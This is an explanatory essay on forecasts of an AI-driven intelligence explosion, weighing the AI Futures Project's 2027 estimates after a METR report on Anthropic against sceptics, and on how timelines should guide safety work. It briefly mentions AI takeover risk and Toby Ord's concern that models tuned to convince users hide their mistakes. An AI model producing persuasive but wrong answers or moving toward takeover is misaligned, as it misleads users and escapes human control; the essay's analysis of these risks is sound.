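This is a respectable record for such a detailed scenario, especially since most of its authors considered it fast. The project also judged that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones, close to the scenario's six months. But China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026.

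The average also combines measures as different as benchmark scores, revenue and data centres. AI's speed-up of software research, the measure that matters most for an explosion, was much further behind schedule than the others. This was partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

Three months later, the same measure appeared to be five months *ahead* of the scenario.

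### From a doubled pace to 2027

METR judged that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the normal pace is 1, doubling adds 1, and 80% of that increase brings the pace to 1.8. Starting from METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 instead gives 1.72. Treating the acceleration as multiplicative gives a similar result, 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74. Lifland and colleagues used 1.7 in the November update.

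This figure applies to the overall pace of progress, so it implies a much larger increase in the productivity of research labour. Yet in August, one input to Kokotajlo's estimate was Greenblatt's private view that AI was making research labour only 1.7 times as productive. AI may have improved quickly between the two estimates, but the earlier one was probably also too low.

Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026 at less than 4%. METR's findings suggest that the December rebuild had lowered the estimate of AI's early contribution too far, although the old model's treatment of diminishing returns was still wrong.

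Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each index point | July or December 2027 |
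| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method doesn't assume that progress gets faster than it was in late 2026, so it doesn't depend on a runaway feedback loop. The September date comes from allowing for uncertainty in the settings. The fourth method gives December if staff's reports of their labour uplift are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier and the whole speed-up has happened since.

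The last method, which gives the earliest date, keeps the old model and discards every simulated run that doesn't match METR's measurements. The remaining runs tend to have AI with better research taste. In the median one, AI had matched a median human researcher by September 2026. These runs also include further acceleration from automation, which the research-taste method leaves out. The dates moved later when Lifland and colleagues added a second requirement, that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May.

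The forecasters weighed these dates with other evidence to make the official forecast. They all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Even Kokotajlo had previously given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Patel reported that by late November Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra started from the same report but worked backwards, asking how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double.

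If AI speeds up algorithms but not the supply of training chips, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of AI progress. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty in METR's figures. If labour and experiments are equally important for finding better algorithms, and the supply of chips for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.

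The last step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guessed that after several months the uplift needed was about tenfold. She called the number very uncertain, but noted that it was close to the twelvefold figure Anthropic's staff had reported informally.

A tenfold uplift would be close to full automation. On Kokotajlo's August settings, it is only about one doubling, or five months, short of AC, though this comparison is rough because those settings were for coding alone. Cotra's argument for superintelligence within a year is that better AI raises the uplift further, which produces still better AI sooner.

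The assumption about chips is the weak point, since Anthropic may have given its researchers more of them, as Tadepalli argued. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, Cotra's formula requires a labour uplift of 6.25 with no extra chips, but only 3.1 if computing power for experiments has doubled relative to its old trend. The match with the informal twelvefold figure doesn't resolve this uncertainty.

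Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic had crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration doesn't depend on exactly how much of the acceleration AI caused. The policy counts the whole acceleration as long as automation is a plausible cause, so a doubled pace could qualify even though AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup.

This remains uncertain because the policy's baseline is Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, while METR's is an average. If Anthropic had an earlier and faster stretch, the ratio as the policy defines it is below two. The policy also covers overall capabilities, not only the well-specified tasks that METR's doubling covers.

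### How much the agreement is worth

Most of the project's November methods point to 2027, but they share much of their evidence. All the recent data on AI-assisted research come from Anthropic, several of the dates rely on METR's report, and the research-taste method is a simplified version of the full model. If METR's figure is too high, or if Anthropic is an unusual company, several of the dates would move later together. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3. In that case AI's share would be about 1.2, and the old model would have to account for much less.

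The labour-uplift method relies less on METR's report than most of the other methods do, and it gives the latest date, mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think that an exponential may be too conservative for this method, but that the staff reports it uses may be too optimistic.

The trends are also very short. If progress was 1.2 times as fast as normal in May and 1.7 times in November, AI's contribution above the normal pace grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, a factor of 3.5. Another year of growth at that rate would make progress 9.6 times as fast as normal. If the May figure was really 1.4, the same calculation gives 3.1 times. A straight line through the original two points gives 2.7 times. All three projections are reasonable given what is known, but only the first looks like an intelligence explosion within the year. Mowshowitz makes the general point that small differences in how fast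 an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

Anthropic's automation figures have the same problem. The share of research that AI did with only high-level supervision was 1% in March and 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve passes 99% in April 2027. Even 100% would not necessarily mean SAR, because people would still be supervising.

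The benchmark data also allow different readings. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the points quite well. METR had ruled out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a milder acceleration. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.7. dprkay also noticed that two of METR's unreleased models seemed to be versions of public ones, with scores less than two points apart. At the new trend, that gap equals only three weeks of progress, so such pairs add less information than separate models would.

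The February 2027 date has a further weakness, because it comes from a model that had just failed. Filtering is the right response if the model is sound and reality happened to follow one of its less likely paths. But a result that the model gave less than 4% is also evidence against the model, and the filtered forecast ignores this by keeping confidence in the model at 100%. Someone who had been 80% confident in the model, and who thought some alternative would have given the same result a 20% chance, should be only 44% confident in the model after seeing the result.

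The runs that survived the filter tend to have AI matching a median researcher's taste by September 2026, a prediction that can be checked. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a group that tests this skill, in which the Claude model Opus 5 matched human experts. But those tests used tasks with checkable answers, and much of research taste is choosing a direction when nobody can check the choice for months. METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own is compatible with median taste, but it is a reason to doubt that AI was already close to replacing researchers.

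Lifland and colleagues acknowledged several of these problems. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. They also adjusted the model's parameters and structure to find out why it had failed, but reached no strong conclusion. Their best defence is that the 2027 date does not depend on the full model. Their research-taste extrapolation still reaches SAR in 2027 if progress continues at its recent rate.

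This defence works better for SAR than for what follows it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He thinks it is only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

His reason is that the feedback loop has several links, and METR's findings are more informative about some than others. More capable AI clearly supplied much more research labour than he had expected. This labour sped up progress without an immediate shortage of chips, which is evidence against the strictest view of that bottleneck. But a shortage could appear later, and some new algorithms may help only in ever-larger training runs. One of the methods the project used to arrive at 2027 was Davidson's own simple model,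 which gives its date only if an explosion happens. He is less confident of an explosion than the project seems to be. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, which he thinks the world is not ready for.

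## Reasons to expect a later explosion, or none

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three beliefs that people who work on AI safety often hold together: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years and greatly speed it up, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each belief combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. Many sceptics largely agree about the direction but doubt the speed. They doubt different steps, so evidence that answers one sceptic may not answer another.

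### A median of 2038

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He means AI that is capable of taking over the world and has doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. He chose this milestone because it marks the deadline for making AI safe. It is more demanding than SAR, so part of the gap between Ord's date and the AI Futures Project's 2027 comes from the different milestones.

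Ord disagreed mainly about the date, and only tentatively. He could not rule out that transformative AI would arrive within nine months, or even that a company had already built it in secret. He thought it could well arrive before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029, but probably wouldn't.

Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, cites Erdil as an example of someone with long timelines, giving his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. By November, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The essay also cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "short timelines" meant roughly ten to twenty years before ChatGPT. By that standard, Ord's date would have counted as short.

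One of Ord's doubts is about what AI research requires. It may consist mostly of hill climbing, which means making many small changes to current designs and keeping the ones that help. Or it may depend on rare creative ideas, such as connectionism (building intelligence out of networks of simple units) and the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. Ord thinks current models may manage the hill climbing, but they have not shown that they can produce such ideas. If superintelligence requires another one, automated research could advance quickly for a while and then stall until somebody has it.

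Ord sees the same gap in mathematics. He was impressed when AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős by connecting two areas that nobody had known to be related. But there are infinitely many true mathematical statements, and someone has to decide which are worth proving and invent new theories. Before Claude Shannon created information theory, nobody could ask how much information a noisy channel can carry. The Navier–Stokes solution, two months after the interview, was a far greater feat of proof than the one Ord discussed, but it doesn't answer his objection because people had posed the problem long before.

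Ord also suspects that models are less capable than they look. Developers optimise them to give answers that users find convincing, so their remaining mistakes may be getting harder to notice rather than rarer. He expected at least one blatant error in an hour of conversation with a mid-2026 model. That impression will soon be out of date, but the argument about creative ideas does not depend on it.

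Even if the feedback loop works, Ord expects a further delay. He compares a new superintelligence to a very bright graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but couldn't yet run Apple. That job requires knowledge of the company's culture, relationships of trust, and perhaps a decade of watching business cycles and other people's failed bets. Many copies of an AI could pool their experience, but they couldn't learn from events that haven't happened yet. Ord estimates that senior-level competence would lag superintelligence by six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

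This argument works better for the wider economy than for AI research. An AI that improves training methods can get the experience it needs by running experiments inside the data centre. It might also be able to take over computer networks without a chief executive's skills. The lag could therefore delay an economic transformation by years but do little to delay the danger.

The strongest evidence against Ord's date came four months later, in METR's report on Anthropic. Hill climbing with AI help was apparently enough to double the company's pace. Patel argues that AI research has plenty of easy gains left for a persistent system that connects ideas from many fields. Whether hill climbing is enough to reach superintelligence is still unknown.

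Ord has not ruled out a fast acceleration. He thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible, and that even a temporary speed-up would be dangerous.

### Counting artificial researchers

A well-known argument for expecting a speed-up compares the growth of human and AI research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI can do grows about 25-fold. The 25-fold figure is the product of growth in computing power for training, growth in computing power for running models, and gains from better algorithms. On this measure, AI effort is growing more than 500 times as fast as human effort. When it catches up, total research effort should rise sharply.

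At these rates, the starting point hardly matters. AI would catch up with people in about 17 months if it did 1% as much research as they do, and in a little over four years if it did a millionth as much.

However, the comparison is uneven because the AI figure includes better hardware and methods, while the human figure is a head count that leaves out the better tools people also get every year. Correcting for this changes little. If better tools doubled each person's output every year, AI starting from 1% would need 22 months instead of 17.

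Whether 25-fold growth can last matters much more. Its parts depend on each other, because companies that stop finding better algorithms will probably also spend less on chips. Many technologies improve very quickly at first and then slow down, as genome sequencing did when its cost stopped falling so fast. If growth dropped to threefold a year, AI would need more than four years to catch up from 1%, and about 13 years from a millionth. The starting point, which nobody knows, would then matter a great deal.

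Three of the points that sceptics made against this argument in 2025 are now out of date because of AI's later progress in mathematics and METR's findings about AI research. They took the disappointing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon withdrew from its developer service, as a possible sign that progress was slowing. They cited a new mathematics test on which the best model scored 25% and all the others less than 5%. They also knew of no case in which language models had significantly accelerated any part of science.

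The sceptics' objection to benchmarks has held up better. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in basically every important cognitive domain within five years, but their evidence was mostly scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. In reply, one of the two agreed that the slowest parts of research can hold back the rest, and put the chance of a software-driven explosion at perhaps 40%. Their main argument depends on AI progress continuing after AI contributes as much to research as people do, and does not require such an explosion.

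### A feedback loop that is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries, is usually optimistic about technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the AI feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He doubts there would be an explosion even if AI did all the research. He expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, without a sudden jump to superintelligence any time soon.

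His estimate is much less favourable to an explosion than the one by Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures imply a loop only about 1.7 times too weak to produce one. The gap between the two estimates is a sign of how uncertain the inputs are.

Naam (2026) takes much of the evidence in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* from OpenAI, where researchers each used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, or about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. These are steep diminishing returns if the number of experiments is a good measure of research. But researchers may use the extra tokens to design better experiments or check the results more carefully, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run however much AI helps. The figures therefore show that AI activity is a poor guide to progress, but they don't measure how much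 progress it produced.

Naam also doubts that enormous numbers of AI agents could make up for the limits of each one. In the experiments he reviewed, more agents often solved problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrank quickly and sometimes seemed to level off. Probability explains part of this. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 agents and 99% with 500. Adding more copies doesn't help if every agent lacks an idea that the problem requires.

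The Navier–Stokes solution, found by about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, shows that a swarm can do much more than speed up routine work. Naam's argument depends on how well fewer agents would have done with more time, which the result doesn't show. He accepts that experimental data is scarce and that the returns from adding agents could improve. If they don't, estimates that treat millions of copies as millions of researchers greatly overstate the workforce.

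Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report contradicted this less than six weeks later, at least for Anthropic.

The report did not change Naam's overall view. On 21 November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts of AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gave horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons implied by *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

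The gap was even wider for the best models available on 1 September. The extrapolation gave them a horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate must have been about 12 minutes.

The twelve-minute figure, which seems far too short for automating research, depends heavily on the 80% requirement. OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time on delegated tasks of two to four hours, and when failures do little damage and are easy to spot, a company can profitably use an agent that fails half the time. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

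Naam's data and METR's also come from different companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he says it was irresponsible of the company to make METR redact its most compelling evidence. The published evidence is compatible with Anthropic being far ahead, but also with its acceleration looking smaller by OpenAI's measures.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's report came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when impressive figures could help the company. Salvaggio also describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, although METR took no payment for it. The commercial motive is a good reason to want the redacted evidence, but METR's estimate was slightly higher than Anthropic's own.

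The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also think an explosion is unlikely. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they argue that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last and new ideas are probably getting harder to find. However, research can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find if *r* is above 1.

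Davidson argues that if AI didn't cause the recent acceleration, something else must have made progress easier, such as the success of reinforcement learning. Each unit of research effort would then be producing more progress than before, which is evidence against steep diminishing returns. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must therefore conclude that at least one link in the feedback loop is stronger than they had thought. But if Anthropic mainly gave its researchers more chips, as Tadepalli suggests, the acceleration is much weaker evidence about either AI labour or the difficulty of finding new ideas.

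Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. The best test of his view is whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising when its supply of research chips stops growing.

### Automation without acceleration

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". They expect it to change society over decades, because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools and reorganise their work around them. On their view, AI could become very capable soon but would not transform the world immediately afterwards.

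Narayanan applied the same reasoning to AI research after Anthropic published its chart of how much research AI was doing. A researcher can delegate a task to AI even if AI cannot do it alone. AI can automate many tasks without automating the process they belong to, and an automated process may not produce faster progress. A feedback loop or an explosion requires still more. Narayanan therefore thought the chart did not imply that superintelligence or an intelligence explosion was close.

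Narayanan's precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since roughly reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code. They ship software moderately faster but still need engineers, and Narayanan considers it unclear whether users are much better off. The modest rise in software releases that Demirer and colleagues measured fits this description.

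A second reason for caution is that science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down even as individual researchers have become more productive. Narayanan calls this the "production-progress paradox". Researchers can easily see that they are producing more papers or experiments, but they often learn only years later which ones mattered, so they may pursue the wrong things in the meantime. AI could make this worse because researchers who use similar models tend to arrive at similar ideas.

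Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because some essential work is hard to describe. He argues that people can hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, which leaves them the work between the tasks. His own group's experiments found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but he doesn't base his argument on these results because developers might fix the problems soon.

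How much this bottleneck slows research depends on how much of that work is left to humans. Companies will be tempted to let AI handle more of it, even if AI does it somewhat worse, because they have to wait for every human decision.

METR's later report is the best reply to Narayanan's comments. METR found faster progress, not just more work, well before AI could do most of the research unsupervised. But the doubling it reported covers only well-specified tasks, and Narayanan's worry about pursuing the wrong things applies most to the abilities that benchmarks miss.

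He expects no sudden change as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%. That prediction is clear enough to test, and simple extrapolations of Anthropic's figures put the share at or near 100% during 2027.

Narayanan does not dismiss the importance of a closed loop in which AI develops AI without people. He welcomes the human bottleneck because it gives people chances to keep control, and he thinks fully autonomous self-improvement is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or computing power.

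### Superhuman AI without an explosion

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's first two essays, is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen but disputes its importance. Almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. In an essay published two weeks after METR's report, he wrote that he was increasingly sceptical that this was the right discussion to have.

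The reason he gave in September, when he introduced Naam's essay, was that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He said it will look "godlike" by 2040 whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027.

Some arithmetic supports him. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice its old level from 2027 to 2040, those 13 years would still contain 26 years of progress at the old rate. A society that prepared only for a sudden explosion, and relaxed when none came, would be badly unprepared for that much progress.

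But the speed of the change matters too. In *AI 2027*, AI makes about 19 years of progress between August and November 2027. At a steady pace of twice the normal rate, the same progress would take nine or ten years, or somewhat less with better chips. That would give researchers time to study each generation of AI before building the next, and governments time to pass laws and learn from their mistakes. In the scenario, they have only a few months. A fast explosion could also give one company a huge lead before its competitors or the public knew what had happened. Smith's argument is therefore a good reason to prepare for powerful AI under any forecast, but it gives little reason to stop asking how suddenly that AI will arrive.

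### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks an intelligence explosion is plausible but doubts that today's language models will lead to one. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet, one closer to the human brain's. Once it exists, he thinks, the step from an unimpressive system to superintelligence could be shorter and more sudden than most forecasts for language models suggest.

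Byrnes's doubts about current models centre on continual learning. A person who spends a year on a problem keeps changing, building new concepts on earlier ones. A language model learns mostly during training. Afterwards it can use whatever its developers put in its context window, but this does not permanently change the model. Companies can train it further, but Byrnes does not believe they can turn this into real continual learning.

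In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He thinks it is wrong to look at a system like GPT-6 and expect it to automate all white-collar work. But he still expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI may become good enough at research to help overcome such weaknesses.

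This is also the strongest reply to Byrnes. Language models might find the algorithm for superintelligence even if they never become superintelligent themselves, in which case an acceleration at companies like Anthropic would bring his kind of explosion closer. If they cannot find it, the date of the explosion depends on when a person does, and no trend in benchmark scores or time horizons would predict that. METR's report has little direct bearing on his view because it shows that current methods are improving faster, while he disputes whether those methods can reach superintelligence at all.

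A long period without an explosion would fit both Byrnes's view and Naam's. Naam could take it as evidence that the feedback loop is weak, but on Byrnes's view it would offer little reassurance, because a sudden explosion could still follow the discovery of the right algorithm.

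## How the expected date changes what is worth doing

People deciding what to work on can't wait for these disagreements to end. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when there will be time for only the crudest responses. Anyone deciding before then needs to estimate both how likely each date is and how much good a project would do if that date were right. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney observes that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to how much good their work could do.

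### A worked example

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an intelligence explosion will come in either two years or twelve, and a team has to choose between two projects. The first takes one year. It cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points if the explosion comes in two years, but by only 0.2 points if it comes in twelve, because much of the work will be out of date by then. The second takes eight years. It achieves nothing if the explosion comes in two years and cuts the risk by one point if it comes in twelve.

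The value of a project is the probability of each date times the good the project does in that case, added up:

value = P(early) × benefit if early + P(late) × benefit if late

With a 40% chance of the early date, the one-year project is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 points, and the eight-year project is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 points.

| Chance of the early date | One-year project | Eight-year project |
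|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 55% | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 62% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The eight-year project is the better choice until the probability of the early date reaches about 62%. At 55%, it is still better even though the early date is more likely.

Real forecasts fall on both sides of that threshold. For example, Lifland and colleagues' estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. If we treat these as chances of the early date, the forecaster at 35% would choose the eight-year project (0.65 against 0.31), and the one at 65% would narrowly choose the one-year project (0.40 against 0.35).

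The ranking depends on the projects' benefits as much as on the probabilities. If the one-year project cut the early risk by 1 point instead of 0.5, the ranking would flip at 44%. Forecasters can debate timelines using benchmark scores and staff surveys, but nobody has comparable data on how much a safety project reduces risk.

### How much anyone can change

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean the good that someone can do given a particular date. It compares worlds where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

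Each person may have more leverage in 2027, partly because fewer people will have had time to join the effort. Effective altruism, which supplies many of the safety community's staff and much of its money, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, so each person would be a much smaller part of the effort. Governments and other funders would also have had years to get involved. Safety researchers have unusually close links to the leading AI companies today, and they might have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

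But this advantage shrinks if many teams act on it. If so many took up one-year projects that one more project would cut the early risk by only 0.25 points, the ranking in the example would flip at 76%.

Forethought expects that if AI research is automated by 2027, the safety community will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money well in time, because new organisations and researchers take years to develop. A donor may therefore have more leverage if automation comes in 2035, even if a researcher has more if it comes in 2027.

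Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the world that avoids one goes on to do well. Two Forethought authors separately estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, mainly by multiplying their guesses at the chances of avoiding other disasters. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, one gave 0.21 for an intelligence explosion in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043 for the same years. They thought a 2027 explosion was more likely to leave a handful of people in control of nearly everything, and a 2045 explosion was more likely to give authoritarian governments a large say.

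The two authors differ almost fivefold on how good the future would be after a 2027 explosion, but both rate a 2035 explosion higher, by 29% and 54%. If the late case in the worked example were better by the same proportions, the ranking would flip at 67% or 71%. These estimates are rough guesses, and the authors say they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on a different day.

They tentatively conclude that people who can start work on takeover risk immediately should focus on an intelligence explosion at the early end of a two-to-ten-year range, and that funders should focus on one nearer 2035. For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, they favour focusing on explosions more than ten years away, because the world is then more likely to survive and benefit from the work.

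An early explosion is probably more dangerous, but the extra danger makes work more useful only if people can reduce it. A project that doubles the odds of a good outcome raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but from 1% to only about 2%. Delaney concludes that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely has reason to work on unusually early explosions, where they will find most of the remaining risk, while someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may do more good by preparing for a late explosion, where there is still a reasonable chance of success.

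Other people would rather delay the intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz writes, "We need more time." The formula above takes the probabilities as given, but a slowdown would change them and make slow research more valuable. In the example, moving ten percentage points of probability from the early date to the late one raises the value of the eight-year project from 0.60 to 0.70.

One commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought the safety community did too much work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) and too little on delay. The commenter had seen almost no research on how to solve the other problems of advanced AI if timelines were short.

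### Work that takes years at any budget

Some research takes years no matter how many people join. A problem might need 100 researcher-years of work, five of which must be done in sequence because each step depends on the result of the last. Researchers call this sequential part "serial" work. A larger team can do the other 95 researcher-years in parallel, but even thousands of people would need five years to finish.

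*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. AI research has similar limits, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

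Trammell is writing about how fast AI could improve itself, but safety research also has steps that depend on each other, which affects how much of it people can leave to later AI. Automated researchers could start with identical knowledge and share their code and experiment logs, so they may be very good at work that splits into many pieces, but they would help less with a long series of slow experiments. They also tend to share the same biases, which could slow progress. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

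Forethought expects that people can leave less work to AI if timelines are short, even though capable AI would arrive sooner. If AI research is automated by 2027, progress will probably be so fast that people have little time to use human-level AI researchers before superintelligence arrives. A later explosion would probably be slower, and funders might then be able to employ huge numbers of these researchers on safety for a long time. This argument depends on later explosions being slower, which Kokotajlo, for one, was not sure about.

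### The case for concentrating on early dates

A commenter who agreed with much of *Broad Timelines* still thought most people should focus on short timelines, even though the commenter gave only a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and 25% within two and a half. The commenter argued that work on an early explosion has more leverage because that case is more neglected, more dangerous and easier to plan for, since the world will have changed less by then. Such work would also stay fairly useful if the explosion came late, whereas work aimed at a late explosion tends to be less useful if it comes early.

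The order of the work matters too. Delaney points out that it is easier to move from urgent work to slow work than the reverse, because a late explosion leaves time to make a new plan. In the worked example, a team that finishes the one-year project and sees no explosion still has time for the eight-year one. If the benefits add up, doing the quick project first is worth 0.5 points in the early case and 1.2 in the late case. Doing the slow project first is also worth 1.2 in the late case but nothing in the early case, so the quick project should come first however small the chance of an early explosion is.

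This argument is strong, but it works only if the team eventually starts the slow project. The team has four years to spare. If it responds to a striking new model every year by taking on one more urgent project, by the fifth year it will be too late to finish the slow one before the explosion. Forethought also warns that putting off long-term work can have drawbacks. A safety research community in China, for example, would probably take a long time to build and would matter most if the explosion is late.

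*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) makes a more urgent case. Jurkovic wrote it eight days after METR published its report on Anthropic, and thought the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028 if nobody slowed down. Jurkovic also argued that if the leading company failed to solve alignment during the explosion, then in a substantial share of cases only a pause or aggressive pacing (deliberately slowing frontier development) within the next six to twelve months could prevent catastrophe. Jurkovic thought most nontechnical people in AI safety were not doing anything likely to help in that time, and should probably switch to campaigning for a slowdown.

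That advice is justified only if there is a high chance of an early explosion, a campaign has a realistic chance of winning a slowdown within a year, and extra campaigners would noticeably improve the campaign's chances. Jurkovic would still have some people work on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

### The case for a spread of bets

Ord agrees that early dates deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify, but he objects to treating them as certain. He asked Wiblin to imagine a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only an evacuation plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have spent building the earthworks.

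A community has enough people to prepare for both early and late dates, and it usually should, because the tenth team on a problem tends to add less than the first. If doubling the number of people on a problem always adds the same amount of good, the best split is proportional to each date's probability times its leverage. For example, if the early date has a 40% chance and twice the leverage, its weight is 0.8 against 0.6 for the late date, so 57% of people should work on it, compared with 40% if the leverage were equal.

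Ord uses a book as an example of slow work, because planning, writing and publishing one, and waiting for it to have an effect, takes about five years. In March 2026 he gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, which leaves the book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guessed that if someone's best option before considering timelines would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after considering them.

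The discount needed to change the choice depends on the next-best option. If a book would do three times as much good as the best quick project, it remains the better choice as long as it has more than a one-in-three chance of being in time. On Ord's forecast, the chance is well above that. Kokotajlo's forecast gives an explosion more than an even chance before 2029, so a five-year book has less than an even chance of being in time, and possibly less than one in three.

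Ord's career includes several slow projects that succeeded. In 2009 he helped launch Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate much of their income, and it now has more than 10,000 members. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about the largest risks to humanity, because he feared AGI might be too close, but he now considers it one of the best things he has done. Because these examples were picked with hindsight, from years when no intelligence explosion came, they show how much good a slow project can do but not how likely the next one is to finish in time.

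Preparing for a late explosion also calls for different work. By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, and the leading companies may have changed. Ord would therefore rely less on plans that suit today's politicians and companies. He told Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if timelines are two years, but could be the most important project if they are ten.

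It is unclear whether the safety community already leans too far towards early dates. Ord suspected that it did, though he admitted that nobody can easily see all of its work. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* describes several kinds of quick work as underfunded, including live demonstrations for decision-makers and public campaigns, given forecasts of a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within five to ten years. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people are working too slowly. These are all impressions, since nobody has published a count of projects by when they would become useful.

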